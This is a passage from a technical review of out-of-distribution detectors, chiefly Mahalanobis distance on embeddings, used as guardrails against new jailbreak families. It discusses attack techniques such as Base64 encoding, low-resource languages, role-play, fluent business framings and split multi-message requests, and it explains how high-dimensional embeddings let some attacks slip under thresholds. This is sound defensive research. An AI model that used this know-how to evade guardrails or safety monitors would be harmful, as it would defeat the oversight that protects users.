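# Detecting new kinds of attack on language models by their distance from known inputs, when attackers adapt

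## The problem and the argument for detection by distance

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers turn one into a chat assistant by training it further to follow instructions and to refuse requests for dangerous or illegal help. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get an answer that this safety training taught the model to refuse. Some people write jailbreaks by hand, often as a role-play. Others use a program to search for strings of characters that make the model comply, use a second language model to rewrite a request until it works, or translate the request into a language such as Zulu, which safety training tends to cover sparsely. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, sorts attacks by such differences in technique. The jailbreaks that one technique produces make up an *attack family*. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy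 of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) instead sorts attacks by the weakness in training that they exploit, so one of its groups can contain many families.

Safety training fails often enough that many developers add a *guardrail*, a separate filter that checks prompts before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user, and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Adding a guardrail doesn't change the model, and the filter can be far smaller than the model it protects. An attacker then has to get past both the guardrail and the model's safety training. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail lets it through and the model still produces the harmful content.

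### Why a filter can miss a new attack

Most guardrails are classifiers. Their builders train a network to distinguish prompts labelled safe from prompts labelled unsafe, but this training does not determine how the network will classify a prompt unlike either group.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) show the difficulty with a small test in *AdaptiveGuard*. They gave LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used guardrail from Meta, 100 unsafe plain-English prompts from Aegis, a public collection, and it blocked 72%. They then put the same requests into three other formats without changing their content. LlamaGuard blocked 50% when a role-play template called SmartGPT wrapped the request, 20% when a technique called Code Chameleon embedded it in program code, and 12% when it was written in Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into a string of letters and digits.

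With 100 prompts per format, chance could move each figure by up to about ten points either way, too little to explain the fall from 72% to 12%. But the test recorded only whether LlamaGuard flagged a prompt. The 88 Base64 prompts that got past it cannot all be counted as successful jailbreaks in Wang and colleagues' sense, because some language models might have refused them or failed to decode them.

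In a larger comparison, *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found a similar pattern. The third version of LlamaGuard flagged 97.4% of plainly worded harmful requests but 28.9% of jailbreaks, and it wrongly flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts. Fomin had no control over what Meta put in LlamaGuard's training data, so this gap combines the effects of novelty and disguise.

Language models have the same weakness, and researchers described it there first. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called it *mismatched generalization*. A model learns from a huge and varied body of text, which teaches it to read Base64. Its safety training covers much less and probably contains no requests in Base64. The model can therefore read and obey an encoded instruction that nobody trained it to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) says that more recent models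 have the same problem, because their safety training uses limited data, tends to overfit to the patterns in it, and fails against patterns outside it. A guardrail trained on English sentences can fail in the same way.

However, new attacks need not look odd. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) wrote 145 new prompts, most of them harmful requests in fluent prose, posed as business or research questions. Qwen3Guard-8B, a guardrail from Alibaba, classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy also fell, from 51.1% to 24.8%, but this is probably an artefact of the mix of prompts. The public set seems to include many harmless prompts, which LlamaGuard nearly always passes, and its accuracy across all the harmful prompts in the test was only 21.8%.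 The set of new prompts is also small, and Young wrote it with guardrails' likely weaknesses in mind. Still, strange formatting does not easily explain the Qwen3Guard result.

### Distance as a warning sign

One response is to check whether a prompt resembles any known input, as well as whether it resembles known attacks. A detector then needs a way to measure resemblance. As a language model processes a text, it produces lists of numbers. Engineers can take one of these lists, or average several, to get a vector that represents the whole text, called its *embedding*. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama model that Fomin studied, an embedding has 4,096 numbers, so each prompt is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Texts of a similar kind tend to be near one another.

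Suppose engineers build a distance detector by embedding several thousand known prompts, safe and unsafe, and recording where the points fall. A new prompt that lands among these points resembles the known data and is called *in-distribution*. One that lands far from all of them is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. The detector measures how far each new prompt lies from the known classes and flags it if the distance exceeds a set threshold. This method predates jailbreaks. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the known points spread in each direction, as a mature tool for detecting OOD inputs and lists several recent uses of it in language-model safety.

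A prompt can be in-distribution and still be unsafe. A blunt request for help with a crime, for example, is close to known unsafe prompts, so handling it is left to an ordinary classifier or the model's own refusal. The distance test is for inputs unlike the classifier's training data.

### How to measure a detector

LlamaGuard's scores of 72% and 12% don't measure how many harmless prompts it would also have blocked. A filter that blocked everything would have scored 100% in all four formats. A fair evaluation of a detector therefore needs at least two numbers, and an invented set of counts shows how to calculate them.

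| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless prompts | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The *true-positive rate* (TPR), also called recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 150 out of 200, or 75%. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Attacks are much rarer in real traffic than in this table. If the same 200 attacks arrived among a million harmless prompts, the detector would flag 150 attacks and 50,000 harmless prompts.

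Both rates depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes the detector flag more attacks and more harmless prompts. Engineers usually choose the threshold from a sample of harmless prompts. For a target FPR of 5%, they set it at the score that 95% of the sample falls below. This 5% is the *nominal* rate, which can differ from the *realised* rate, the share of harmless prompts that the detector flags in use.

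Researchers often compare detectors without choosing a threshold by reporting the *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against FPR at every threshold). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. In a controlled experiment, Fomin trained classifiers on a pool of 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts to measure how much worse they did on unfamiliar data. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, AUROC was 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing, it fell to 0.912.

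A detector can have an AUROC above 0.9 and still catch no attacks at a low FPR. Suppose every attack scores higher than 92 out of 100 harmless prompts and lower than the other eight. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags only the top five harmless prompts catches no attacks. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found almost exactly this in *Beyond AUROC* when they tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's internal representations with stored harmless and malicious examples. On jailbreaks that attach an optimised string of characters to a request, with Llama-3 as the underlying model, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918. At a threshold with a nominal FPR of 5% (the realised rate was 3.2%), it caught one prompt in 500.

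A fourth measure, *FPR@95*, is the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of attacks. It too can make a detector look better than it is. On Llama-2, Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK's detection rate for the same family jumped from 11.4% to 100% as the realised FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Its FPR@95 was therefore at most 7.6%, which looks respectable, but an operator who could tolerate only 5.4% would have missed nearly nine in ten of these attacks. For a filter in daily use, the most informative measure is the TPR for each family at a false-positive rate the operator can accept.

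### The argument in four premises

The case for detection by distance can now be stated in full.

1. A new attack family produces inputs unlike those to which engineers fitted the detector.
2. The embedding keeps that difference as distance.
3. Ordinary traffic stays inside the threshold.
4. An attacker cannot bring an attack inside the threshold without losing its effect.

The argument's conclusion is that a detector flagging every input beyond the threshold will catch new attack families with few false alarms, and will keep catching them when attackers try to evade it.

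For premise 1, Yang and colleagues reason that builders mostly train guardrails on unsafe requests in natural language, whereas jailbreaks often exploit unexpected formats or phrasing. Mismatched generalization gives this some support, since an attacker looking for gaps in safety training should look where the training data are sparse. But the detector has its own data, which may be sparse in different places from the language model's. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt also identified a second way safety training fails, in which a prompt puts the model's objectives of being helpful and being safe in conflict, for example by presenting a request as educational. Such prompts don't need unusual text, and Young's business and research framings look similar to them.

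Premise 2 concerns the network that produces the embedding, which may place two very different texts close together if the difference never mattered to the task it learned. In the embeddings that Fomin examined, prompts from the same dataset had an average similarity of 0.751, compared with 0.662 for prompts from different datasets, so the embeddings do carry some information about a text's origin. But the gap is modest, and the effect of a jailbreak technique has to be distinguishable from the ordinary variation in what people type.

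That variety is also a problem for premise 3. A user might paste in an error log or ask for help with a poem in Tagalog, and neither prompt looks much like a collection of short English questions. If such harmless prompts often fall beyond the threshold, the operator has to raise it, and more attacks can then stay below it. Premise 3 can't be judged apart from the first two, because the same threshold applies to both attacks and harmless prompts.

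The argument depends most on premise 4 once attackers know that a detector exists. The premise is appealing because a plain harmful request sits well inside the threshold, but the language model refuses it. To get an answer, the attacker disguises the request, and the disguise makes it strange. If the attack works because the request is strange, making the request ordinary should make the attack fail. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the premise amounts to the claim that no prompt within the attacker's reach meets both conditions of success, passing the filter and obtaining the harmful answer. A single wording that looks ordinary and still works would be a counterexample, provided an attacker could find it with a feasible amount of effort.

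### A new family is one thing, an adapting attacker another

People often treat two separate questions about an attack as one. The first is whether the attack belongs to a new family, meaning one with no examples in the data used to train, fit or tune the detector. The second is whether the attacker adapts by learning something about the detector and shaping inputs to evade it.

An attack can be new to a detector without being adaptive, or the reverse. Base64 jailbreaks circulated in 2023, but they would still be new to a detector fitted years later to English prompts alone. They would not be adaptive, because the people who devised them had never heard of that detector. An attacker might instead take a role-play template that the detector's builders know well and reword it, watching the filter's response each time, until a version passes. That attack is adaptive but belongs to a known family.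 The hardest case for a defender is an attack that is both new and adaptive.

Published tests address different questions, and some researchers state which one theirs addresses. Tehabsim and colleagues assume an attacker who submits published jailbreaks without access to the detector, and they exclude attackers who adapt. Fomin warns that holding out whole datasets measures how well a classifier handles a fixed change in its inputs, and that a classifier that handles it well may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it. A high catch rate on unseen families is therefore evidence for premises 1 and 2, but it has almost no bearing on premise 4, because nobody in such a test was trying to bring an attack within the distance threshold.

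## How class-conditional distance detectors work

A class-conditional distance detector builds a statistical model of each known class, such as safe prompts and unsafe prompts, and measures how far a new input lies from the nearest one. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed the standard version for image classifiers, to catch pictures of things the classifier had never learned and pictures altered to fool it. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) applied it to text embeddings from transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. The aim was to help a dialogue system recognise requests it had no function for, and neither paper dealt with jailbreaks.

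### The calculation

Engineers start with a set of labelled prompts and a network that turns each prompt x into an embedding f(x), a vector of d numbers read from a layer they choose. Lee and colleagues used the layer just before the classifier's output, and in a fuller version combined scores from several layers. Yang and colleagues, whose AdaptiveGuard applies the method to prompts, used the second-to-last layer of GPT-2, a small language model they had trained to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. They averaged that layer's vectors over all the tokens (word fragments) in the prompt.

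For each class c, the engineers average the embeddings of its examples to get the *class mean*, μ_c.

They also need to know how widely the points scatter. They subtract from every embedding the mean of its own class, and from these differences they estimate a *covariance matrix*:

Σ = average over all examples of (f(x) − μ_c)(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so each product is a d-by-d table. The diagonal of Σ contains the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together. All the classes share one Σ, so every example contributes to the estimate. This assumes that each class scatters in the same way around its own mean.

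The *Mahalanobis distance* from an input to class c is then

d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and multiplying by it scales each deviation by the spread of the known data in that direction. Podolskiy and colleagues give an equivalent form that makes this easier to see. Rotate the axes until the known data are uncorrelated along them. Write y_i for the input's deviation from the class mean along axis i, and λ_i for the variance of the known data along that axis. Then

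d_c(x)² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_d²/λ_d

A deviation of 3 units along an axis with variance 1 adds 9 to the squared distance, but along an axis with variance 100 it adds only 0.09.

Finally, the detector takes the smallest class distance and flags the input if that distance exceeds a threshold. Yang and colleagues tried the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of their training prompts' scores as the threshold. Many papers leave out the square root, or reverse the sign so that a high score means a familiar input. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) does both. Neither change affects the order of inputs from most to least familiar, so the detector makes the same decisions if the threshold is changed in the same way.

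The same distances can classify familiar inputs by assigning each one to the class with the nearest mean. Lee and colleagues found this rule about as accurate as the image classifier that produced the embeddings. They could also add a class without retraining the network by computing its mean and updating Σ. A security team could add a newly confirmed attack family in the same way.

### A worked example in two dimensions

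Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The safe mean is (0, 0) and the unsafe mean is (4, 0). In both classes the variance is 1 horizontally and 4 vertically, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. If each class is Gaussian, meaning its points follow a bell curve in every direction, 99% of them lie within a Mahalanobis distance of 3.03 from their mean. This example uses 3.03 as the threshold.

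| Point | Distance to safe mean | Distance to unsafe mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 6) | √(2²/1 + 6²/4) = 3.61 | √(2²/1 + 6²/4) = 3.61 | Unfamiliar, so the detector flags it |
| (3, 1) | √(3²/1 + 1²/4) = 3.04 | √(1²/1 + 1²/4) = 1.12 | Familiar, classed as unsafe |
| (0.5, 1) | √(0.5²/1 + 1²/4) = 0.71 | √(3.5²/1 + 1²/4) = 3.54 | Familiar, classed as safe |

Because the variances are unequal, Mahalanobis distance can rank points differently from Euclidean distance. The point (0, 5) is five units from the safe mean, but its Mahalanobis distance is only 2.5, so the detector accepts it. The point (−3.5, 0) is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance, but the detector flags it because its Mahalanobis distance is 3.5. Safe prompts rarely fall that far from the mean horizontally.

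The detector would class any prompt whose embedding is (0.5, 1) as safe, even a jailbreak, because the text affects the result only through those two numbers.

### What the early tests found

Lee and colleagues tested the method on a network trained to recognise the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They used photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images and set the threshold to accept 95% of the familiar ones. The distance defined above caught 54.5% of the house numbers. A simpler baseline, which flags images that the classifier labels with low confidence, caught 32.5%.

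The figure rose to 96.4% when Lee and colleagues combined layers and made a small calculated change to each image before measuring its distance. They tuned the settings for both steps on a sample that included 1,000 of the unfamiliar images. They then repeated the tests, tuning instead on artificially altered versions of the familiar images. In some pairings this made little difference. But for one network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds of object, the share of house numbers caught fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. A detector tuned on samples of the outliers it will face can therefore look much better than it would against outliers nobody had collected.

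Podolskiy and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing methods that need no unfamiliar examples for fitting. Their main test used CLINC150, a set of requests to a voice assistant in 150 categories, plus 1,000 test requests that fit none of them. They trained RoBERTa, a transformer, to classify the familiar requests, then computed Mahalanobis distances on its embeddings. This detector had an AUROC of 0.984. When set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar requests, it wrongly flagged 6.8% of the familiar ones, compared with 11.6% for a detector using the classifier's own confidence. Straight-line distance did far worse than Mahalanobis distance.

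The leading errors on CLINC150 came from mislabelled requests. For example, the dataset labelled one request for the day's weather forecast as unfamiliar, although weather was among its categories. In other errors, the detector confused requests with similar meanings. It accepted a request to read a friend's text message as familiar, although the assistant could send text messages but not read them. Distance in these embeddings therefore separated different subjects better than different actions on the same subject.

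Training the network on the familiar classes greatly improved detection. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, using the same voice-assistant data and BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa. AUROC rose from 0.755 before training on the 150 categories to 0.979 after it. Podolskiy and colleagues found that training had gathered each category into a tight cluster, with the cluster centres at nearly equal distances from the origin and almost at right angles to one another.

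This supports premise 2, that the embedding keeps a difference as distance, but only for a network with suitable training. A guardrail's network may learn just two classes, which makes it less likely to preserve other differences between texts. Having fewer classes does not necessarily make detection worse, though. When Podolskiy and colleagues merged the 12 categories of ROSTD, another dialogue set, into 3, AUROC stayed at 0.998. The unfamiliar requests there were mainly vague, subjective or emotional remarks, which are probably easier to recognise than a carefully disguised instruction.

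### Estimating the covariance from too few examples

The covariance matrix is harder to estimate than a class mean. GPT-2's embeddings have 768 coordinates, so Σ has 295,296 distinct entries. With fewer than about 768 examples, the estimated matrix has no inverse, because the sample has zero variance in some directions and the formula would have to divide by that variance.

With only somewhat more examples than coordinates, the covariance matrix can be inverted, but the inverse is unreliable. In some directions, the examples will by chance vary less than the class really does. The distance formula divides by these underestimated variances, so ordinary new inputs look far from the class.

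The error is easy to calculate if the classes are Gaussian. The prompts used for fitting have an average squared distance of exactly d from their class means, here 768. For new prompts of the same kind, the average is larger by a factor of about N/(N − d − 1), where N is the number of fitting prompts. With 2,000 fitting prompts, the average for new prompts is about 1,250. The 99th percentile of the fitting prompts' scores is only about 840, so a threshold set there would flag almost every new prompt of the same kind. With 20,000 fitting prompts, the average for new prompts is about 800, and the same rule would flag about 7% of them instead of the intended 1%.

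Setting the threshold on prompts kept out of the fitting corrects the false-positive rate. It doesn't remove the noise from the distances, which makes attacks harder to distinguish from ordinary prompts. For that, statisticians use *shrinkage*, which replaces the estimated matrix with a blend:

Σ_new = (1 − a)Σ + a·s·I

Here s is the average variance across all directions, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and a is a number between 0 and 1. If the average variance is 1 and the sample gives one direction a variance of 0.01, a deviation of one unit in that direction adds 100 to the squared distance. With a = 0.1 the variance becomes 0.109, and the same deviation adds about 9. The blend always has an inverse if a is above zero. However, shrinkage also removes some real information about the shape of the data. At a = 1 every direction has the same variance, and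 the Mahalanobis distance becomes straight-line distance on a different scale.

Engineers can also assume that most of the covariance matrix is zero. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) does this for a detector that joins the embedding of a prompt to the embedding of the model's response. The full matrix would have needed more than eight million parameters, and Tint had 200 generated examples for each class. Tint kept the variance of each coordinate and the covariance between matching coordinates of the prompt and response, which left three numbers to estimate per matching pair, and set the rest to zero. Embedding coordinates do correlate, so the assumption is surely not exactly true, but Tint judged the full matrix unstable without vast amounts of data.

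### Why many coordinates can hide an attack

Large embeddings cause a problem even when the covariance is estimated perfectly. For a Gaussian class, each direction adds 1 to the squared distance on average, so with 768 coordinates the average squared distance for members of the class is 768. Individual members vary around this average, and the 99th percentile is about 862.

Suppose an attack resembles ordinary prompts in every direction except one, where it is s standard deviations from the mean. This shift adds s² to the squared distance on average, so raising it from 768 to 862 takes a shift of about 9.7 standard deviations. In a single measurement, a deviation that large would be overwhelming evidence that something was wrong, but the 94 it adds to the total is no larger than the chance variation in the other 767 directions.

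| Coordinates | Average squared distance | 99th percentile | Shift in one direction that brings the average to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 9.2 | 2.7 standard deviations |
| 15 | 15 | 30.6 | 3.9 standard deviations |
| 768 | 768 | 862 | 9.7 standard deviations |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,309 | 14.6 standard deviations |

The last row has the same number of coordinates as the Llama embeddings that Fomin studied. At each shift in the table, the detector would catch roughly half of the attacks. At a shift of five standard deviations, it would catch about 80% with 15 coordinates and about 5% with 768.

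Morteza and Li (2022), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the same effect in simulations with Gaussian data. They placed unfamiliar points ten standard deviations from every class mean and increased the number of coordinates from 100 to 1,000. The detector accepted more and more of these points, although their distance from the means had not changed. Increasing the number of classes from 10 to 100 also made detection worse.

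However, small shifts in many directions add up. An attack that moved an embedding by only 0.35 standard deviations in each of 768 directions would also raise the average squared distance to 862. The method is therefore suited to detecting attacks that shift the embedding in many directions, and is much weaker against those that shift it in only a few.

This is a reason to select a few informative coordinates before measuring distance. *Revisiting JBShield* proposes a detector called Representation Trajectory Verification, which reduces each prompt to 15 numbers that track a signal related to refusal. The gain in the table depends on which coordinates are selected, because an attack that leaves the selected coordinates unchanged adds nothing to the distance.

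### Where real embeddings depart from the model

The calculation assumes that each class is Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance. Lee and colleagues justified this by showing that, under these assumptions, the probability that an input belongs to each class has exactly the form that a standard neural classifier computes in its final layer. They concluded that the features of a trained classifier "might also follow" such a distribution. Their caution is appropriate because other distributions also give the same class probabilities, so a classifier can be accurate while its embeddings are far from Gaussian.

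Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, checked these assumptions on large image classifiers and found that many violate them. One network, SwinV2, classified 87.1% of ordinary images correctly, but its Mahalanobis detector let through 58.2% of unfamiliar images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. At the same setting, the detector for a less accurate vision transformer (84.5%) let through only 31.3%. SwinV2's embeddings had many more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce, and their spread varied more from class to class. The second network's embeddings were close to the Gaussian model.

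The length of the embedding vectors caused much of the trouble. In SwinV2, images with longer vectors tended to get larger distances, whether or not the images were familiar. A plain black picture produces little activity in the network and therefore a short vector, so the detector could mistake it for a familiar image. Müller and Hein divided every vector by its length before fitting the means and covariance, which consistently improved detection across 44 image models.

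The same correction may help less with prompts, because the class centres already had nearly equal lengths in the RoBERTa embeddings that Podolskiy and colleagues examined on CLINC150. But the image results show that a good classifier can make a poor distance detector, and the reason may not show up in its accuracy. Engineers would therefore have to inspect the embeddings of the network they use.

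Safe and unsafe prompts also make unusually broad classes. A CLINC150 category covers one task, whereas safe prompts include recipes, legal questions and computer code, which may form separate clusters. In the worked example, suppose the vertical variance of 4 came from two tight clusters of safe prompts, around (0, 2) and (0, −2). Their mean is (0, 0), where there are no safe prompts. The detector would still give a new prompt there a distance of zero, the score for the most familiar inputs. Splitting the safe class into topics would reduce the problem, but each topic would then need enough examples.

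The detector can still be useful when an assumption is violated. Engineers can set the threshold from measured scores instead of a Gaussian formula, and they can test the ranking of inputs directly. But a larger distance is no longer guaranteed to mean a less likely input.

Morteza and Li pointed out that the smallest distance isn't quite the right measure of likelihood even when both assumptions hold. An input between two classes could have come from either, so its probability should include both. Their *GEM score* adds the contributions of all k classes:

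GEM(x) = log[exp(−d₁(x)²/2) + … + exp(−d_k(x)²/2)]

A high GEM score means the input is familiar. In theory, GEM is a better measure than the smallest distance if the classes are also equally common. In practice, the nearest class nearly always dominates GEM's sum over the classes. With two classes, GEM can differ from the smallest-distance score by at most 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. On CIFAR-10, the two scores had AUROCs of 0.9323 and 0.9324. A guardrail with two classes therefore has little to gain from using GEM.

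### Variants and what each assumes

Several other detectors use the same components, but some of them no longer measure how unusual an input is. In the table, a high score marks an input as suspicious, and d₀ is the distance from an input to a single Gaussian fitted to all the known data, ignoring class.

| Variant | Score | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One-class | Distance to a model of harmless inputs alone | Harmless inputs form a compact region, and attacks fall outside it |
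| Relative Mahalanobis | Smallest d_c² minus d₀² | New inputs differ in the directions that separate the known classes |
| Contrastive | Distance to harmless examples minus distance to malicious ones | New attacks resemble known attacks more than they resemble harmless inputs |
| Nearest-neighbour | Distance to the k-th closest stored example | Stored examples cover the familiar region densely |
| Separate Gaussians for prompt–response pairs | Log-likelihood under the unwanted class minus log-likelihood under the other | Examples of both classes are available, and each class is roughly Gaussian |

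**One-class detectors** need no attack examples for fitting, so attackers' past choices can't bias them. Podolskiy and colleagues tested a similar detector, which replaced the 150 class means with one mean for all familiar requests. It performed about as well as the full method, and its performance fell less when they reduced the training data. However, a one-class guardrail must treat every unfamiliar prompt as a possible attack, including harmless prompts on new subjects. It also has no model of known unsafe prompts, so it can catch a blunt harmful request only if it lies far from ordinary traffic.

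**Relative Mahalanobis distance** subtracts d₀² to reduce the effect of uninformative coordinates. Ren and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 for the unfamiliar images. The two sets differed clearly along the 120 directions with the largest variance but looked alike in the remaining directions, which still contributed a large part of the total distance. Subtracting d₀² cancelled most of this shared contribution and raised AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811. In a simulation with only one informative coordinate, it raised AUROC from 0.831 to 1. On the voice-assistant data, it raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920 for BERT without further training, but didn't improve it after BERT was trained on the categories.

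Podolskiy and colleagues instead found that, in their trained RoBERTa, unfamiliar requests stood out along the directions with *small* variance. The useful directions evidently depend on the network and its training. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) remarks, without reporting a test, that relative Mahalanobis distance becomes less effective in high dimensions, where correlations are hard to estimate.

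A guardrail with two classes has a more serious problem. The covariance of all the data together equals the shared covariance plus the spread between the class means. Two means lie on a single line, so the two matrices differ along only one direction, and subtracting the distances cancels the contribution of every other direction. In the worked example, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, the overall mean is (2, 0) and the overall variances are 5 and 4. The strange point (2, 6) has a relative score of 13 − 9 = 4. The point (2, 0), midway between the classes, also scores 4 − 0 = 4, because the subtraction has removed the vertical distance that made the first point unfamiliar. Ren and colleagues' image and voice-assistant tests had between 10 and 150 known classes, which left many more directions in the score.

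**Contrastive scores** compare an input's distances from harmless and malicious examples. *Revisiting JBShield* describes one such detector, Representational Contrastive Scoring, for models that accept images as well as text. If both groups share a covariance and the score uses squared distances, the difference between the two distances reduces to a linear classifier. In the worked example it is 8x − 16, where x is the horizontal coordinate, so the vertical coordinate again has no effect. A contrastive detector can catch a new attack family if its attacks fall on the malicious side of the classifier's boundary. But this success would show that the family shares something with known attacks, which is a different claim from premise 1.

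**Nearest-neighbour detectors** don't assume that embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution. They store the embeddings of known examples and measure the distance from a new input to the closest one, or to the k-th closest so that one odd example matters less. They handle separate clusters of safe prompts well, because the empty space between clusters is far from any stored example. They need enough stored prompts to cover everything ordinary users type, and they must search those prompts for each new input. Some versions first divide each vector by its length, so that only its direction counts. Müller and Hein found that their corrected Mahalanobis distance worked better than nearest-neighbour detectors on images. MTK, the detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, combines the nearest-neighbour and contrastive approaches.

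In Tint's **PROOD**, an operator describes an unwanted category in words, such as "harmful or illegal". A language model writes 200 prompts that fit the description and 200 that don't, and the target model answers all of them. PROOD then fits a Gaussian to the embeddings of each group of prompt–response pairs, with a separate covariance for each group. For a new prompt, it recalculates the likelihood ratio after every token of the response and stops when the evidence is strong enough in either direction. If 20 tokens pass without a decision, it accepts the input.

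Including the response could help detect disguised requests, because a prompt full of junk characters may have an odd embedding while the model's answer is ordinary prose about the forbidden subject. Tint used a version of AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, that contained junk text, and PROOD had an AUROC of 0.979 on it. The comparison with earlier detectors is less certain. Tint reports an AUROC of 0.821 and an FPR@95 of 7.8% for COOD, a detector that scores prompts against generated concepts. Those two figures cannot both be right, because a detector that catches 95% of attacks while flagging 7.8% of harmless inputs must have an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.922, or 0.876.

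PROOD's score compares how well an input fits two known groups, although the paper's title calls it an out-of-distribution guardrail. For an input far from both groups, the ratio depends largely on which group's Gaussian is wider in that direction, so a completely unfamiliar prompt can be assigned to either group with high confidence. PROOD also scores the prompt together with the start of the model's answer, so an operator who wants to block the whole answer has to withhold those first tokens from the user until the score is ready.

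## What counts as an unseen attack family

An attack family is *unseen* if the detector's data contain no examples of it. Premise 1 also requires the family's prompts to look unlike those data, which has to be measured. Defining attacks as atypical inputs would make the premise true without measurement, but it would exclude harmful requests written in ordinary prose, even if the language model answered them.

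### Four kinds of novelty

Researchers call a test attack new for at least four reasons. Two of these are a new surface format, such as Base64 or Zulu, and a new strategy of persuasion or storytelling in ordinary sentences, such as a moral argument for breaking the rules. Either change makes a new family because the technique is different.

An attack may also have a new harmful subject or come from a new dataset without using a new technique. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) reports tests of FrameShield, a jailbreak detector, on harmful goals absent from its calibration data. A detector could do well on such a test because the technique was in its calibration data. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes a held-out test of 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts from In the Wild Jailbreak Prompts, a public collection. The training jailbreaks came from the same collection, so the test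 jailbreaks could be different texts that use the same techniques.

An attack's subject is easy to confuse with its technique. Tehabsim and colleagues found that one published set of attacks repeated a single underlying request and varied mainly the string of characters attached to it, so a detector could flag the whole set by recognising that request. They built a version with 850 different requests, and also ran those requests without the attached strings to isolate the effect of the technique.

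The number of families also depends on how finely researchers divide them. Tehabsim and colleagues tested twelve, but three of these use the same persuasive paraphrase method and differ only in the model that wrote the paraphrases, so holding out only one would leave its technique in the training data.

### New to a reader, new to an embedding

A prompt can look strange to a person and ordinary to a network, or the reverse.

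| Case | New to a reader? | New to an embedding? |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful request in Base64 | Yes | Probably, though a network that can decode Base64 may place it near the plain request |
| A harmful request in fluent business prose | No | Probably not, unless the embedding separates intent from wording |
| A harmful request split into innocuous messages | Not in any single message | No, if the detector embeds each message separately |
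| A harmless recipe in Base64 | Yes | About as much as the harmful request in Base64 |

Premise 1 fits the Base64 request well. It fails for the fluent request, which is probably neither new to the reader nor far from known inputs in the embedding. Young's business and research framings were of this kind.

Splitting a request across several messages can evade a detector that scores each message separately. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied attempts to extract a chatbot's *system prompt*, the hidden instructions its developer gave it, over many queries. When these queries were mixed into ordinary conversations, a detector that scored each query separately caught 69% of them. Adding information about similarities between queries raised this to 100%. The evidence of an attack was in the sequence of queries, so most of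 the missed ones may have looked ordinary on their own.

If all the attacks in a test are in Base64 and all the harmless prompts are in plain English, a detector that only recognizes Base64 will get a perfect score. The test therefore needs harmless prompts in Base64 too.

What counts as unusual to a network can also be hard to guess from the text. Fomin analysed Llama's embeddings with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number, called a feature, ideally tracks one concept. For one prompt, a role-play in plain English about an AI called ARIA, the most active of the ten features that contributed most to its score was labelled "Non-English/encoding". A person reading the prompt would not have called it encoded, though the label may be too narrow, since each label came from a summary of the texts that activate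 the feature most.

### What held-out tests measure

Researchers simulate an unseen attack by removing some data from training and testing the detector on it. The result depends on which data they remove.

| Test | Removed from training | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-validation | A random share of all prompts | The detector handles more prompts from the same sources |
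| Leave one dataset out | Everything from one collection | It handles a new source, though other collections may contain the same techniques |
| Leave one category out | All collections of one broad kind, such as plain harmful requests | It carries over from other broad kinds of attack |
| Leave one family out | Everything made with one technique | It handles a new technique, though perhaps from a familiar source |

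Fomin compared the first three on data that included jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and *prompt injections*, which are instructions planted in text, such as an email, that a model will process. The detectors were mostly linear classifiers trained on embeddings from four language models.

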